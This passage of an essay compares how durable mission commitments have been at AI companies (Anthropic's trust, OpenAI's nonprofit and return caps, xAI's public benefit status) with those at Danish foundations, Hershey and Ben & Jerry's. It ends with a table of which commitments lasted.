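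In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales describe a related process they call "amoral drift," in which a takeover leads a company to do something its original shareholders, as a group, did not want. In an example with invented numbers, a company worth $100 million could earn another $10 million by polluting a river, but its shareholders would all vote against doing so. A bidder then offers them $105 million for the company. Each small shareholder reasons that one refusal will not save the river, so most of them sell. The bidder pollutes the river and makes $5 million.

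Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, applied the idea to AI companies after OpenAI's crisis, arguing that even inventive governance would struggle to restrain the profit motive. He has since discussed Anthropic's filing on a Lawfare podcast, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier 2026). Microsoft, which has no charitable mission, offered to hire OpenAI's staff, and this could have given it most of what made the company valuable without anyone having to buy the shares.

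This drift usually happens when a bidder buys control. The founders' share at Anthropic prevents that, because a bidder can't buy control without the founders, and Danish foundations prevent it too. But neither can stop customers and researchers from moving to a competitor, so the argument still applies to a company with a perfectly secure board. It applies least to a company like Carlsberg, whose customers can take years to leave.

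### Staff, founders and the power to amend

Employees who can leave have some power to block a company's decisions by threatening to quit. If they own stock, as Aprill and colleagues observed of OpenAI's staff, that threat can protect their wealth as well as their principles.

But the threat does not always weaken a mission. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a company overseen by a trust, and Hershey's workers helped keep their company under a charity's control. What staff do with their power depends on what they want and on whether someone else can pay for their work. DeepMind's founders wanted more independence for the sake of the public, but Google refused them even though their skills were in great demand. Sutskever and Mira Murati had both seen what happened at OpenAI when guardians used their power over investors. Each started an AI company after leaving, and neither gave outside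 guardians that power, according to Fried and Reiter.

A related explanation is that a commitment is weak if the people who can remove it would be richer or freer without it. This best fits xAI, where Musk could drop a duty that bound his own company. It also fits Google, which would have lost control over research it was paying for if DeepMind had become independent. By contrast, board members of a Danish foundation receive fees but do not own the foundation, so they can't keep the proceeds of a sale.

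Anthropic's trustees are in a similar position, which is one of the better features of the design. The weakness is that the founders and employees who may be able to overrule them do own stock. The founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their equity reduces what they would gain personally, but they might also resent the trust because they sincerely believed the trustees had misjudged a risk.

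The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's is the strongest case against making the guardians of a mission impossible to remove. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on the brand's social mission. In 2021 they announced that the company would not renew the license of its Israeli partner. Boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever stock by American states followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its whole ice cream business.

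Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20–26 billion in the months after the announcement. The dispute probably did not cause most of that, because Unilever's unpopular attempt to buy a consumer health business from the drug company GSK, which became public in January 2022, also drove its shares down. Even so, as Fried and Reiter argue, the directors could impose heavy costs on an owner while bearing none themselves, and the owner looked for a way around them.

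They count only three companies that have given such guardians power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Danish foundations, presumably because these are controlling shareholders themselves rather than guardians placed above a controlling shareholder. If Novo Nordisk forgoes $1 billion of profit, its foundation bears about $280 million of the loss, which gives it a reason to be careful and gives other shareholders a reason to trust it. Anthropic's trustees would bear none of the loss if they made Anthropic forgo profit. OpenAI's nonprofit, with its 26 percent stake, now resembles Novo Nordisk's foundation more closely than it did under the caps. But such a stake also creates a temptation to put profit first, which is more dangerous for a charity whose purpose may require it to stop a product.

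A company that keeps the power to amend its promises can change them later, as xAI most clearly did. That power alone does not explain why promises fail, because nearly every lasting arrangement includes it too. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, changed its charter more than once, but it needed a public authority's approval and used the change to keep control while giving up part of its ownership.

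### Which commitments lasted

The comparison below leaves out promises about conduct, which are harder to date, and includes OpenAI's two main assurances.

| Commitment | Who could block a change | Would those deciding gain from it? | Need for new capital | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsberg Foundation's control | Danish authorities | Not personally | Occasional | Kept since the nineteenth century |
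| Novo Nordisk Foundation's control | Danish authorities | Not personally | Low | Kept, and used successfully in 2025 |
| Hershey trust's control | State attorney general, through a court | Not personally | Low | Kept after an attempted sale in 2002 |
| Anthropic trust's power over the board | A minority of stockholders at first; now perhaps the founders or the employees | Yes, through their stock | Very high | Kept for three years, without a known test |
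| OpenAI nonprofit's control | Attorneys general, through a court | Some of them | Very high | Kept in a narrower form |
| OpenAI's return caps | The nonprofit's board and investors with a contractual veto | Investors and staff | Very high | Removed after six years |
| xAI's public benefit status | Probably nobody outside the company | Yes | High | Dropped in just over a year |

The two OpenAI rows are the most useful to compare because the company, the investors and the need for money were the same. But the attorneys general had firmer legal grounds for defending control than for defending the caps, and investors could calculate how much money the caps would cost them.

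In the other cases too, control lasted longest where somebody outside the company could refuse a change, where the people in charge could not personally profit from it, and where the business could fund itself. An outside power to refuse seems to matter most when money is short. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control even though the company did not fully meet either of the other two conditions.

Anthropic is the best counterexample, since no state official has to approve a change to its trust and the company needs enormous amounts of capital. Its founders designed the structure before investors could demand a different one, and so far they have wanted to keep it. Its survival is therefore better evidence of their intentions than of the trust's strength. That could change when fewer than three founders remain and they lose their 50.1 percent vote. The trust would still elect most of the board, but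 ordinary shareholders would elect the rest.

Companies can still change a promise that requires outside consent, as when the authorities allowed Carlsberg's foundation to own less of the company. But the people who want the change must explain it to someone who gains nothing from agreeing. xAI's owners did not have to explain their change to anyone, and hardly anyone noticed it for more than a year.
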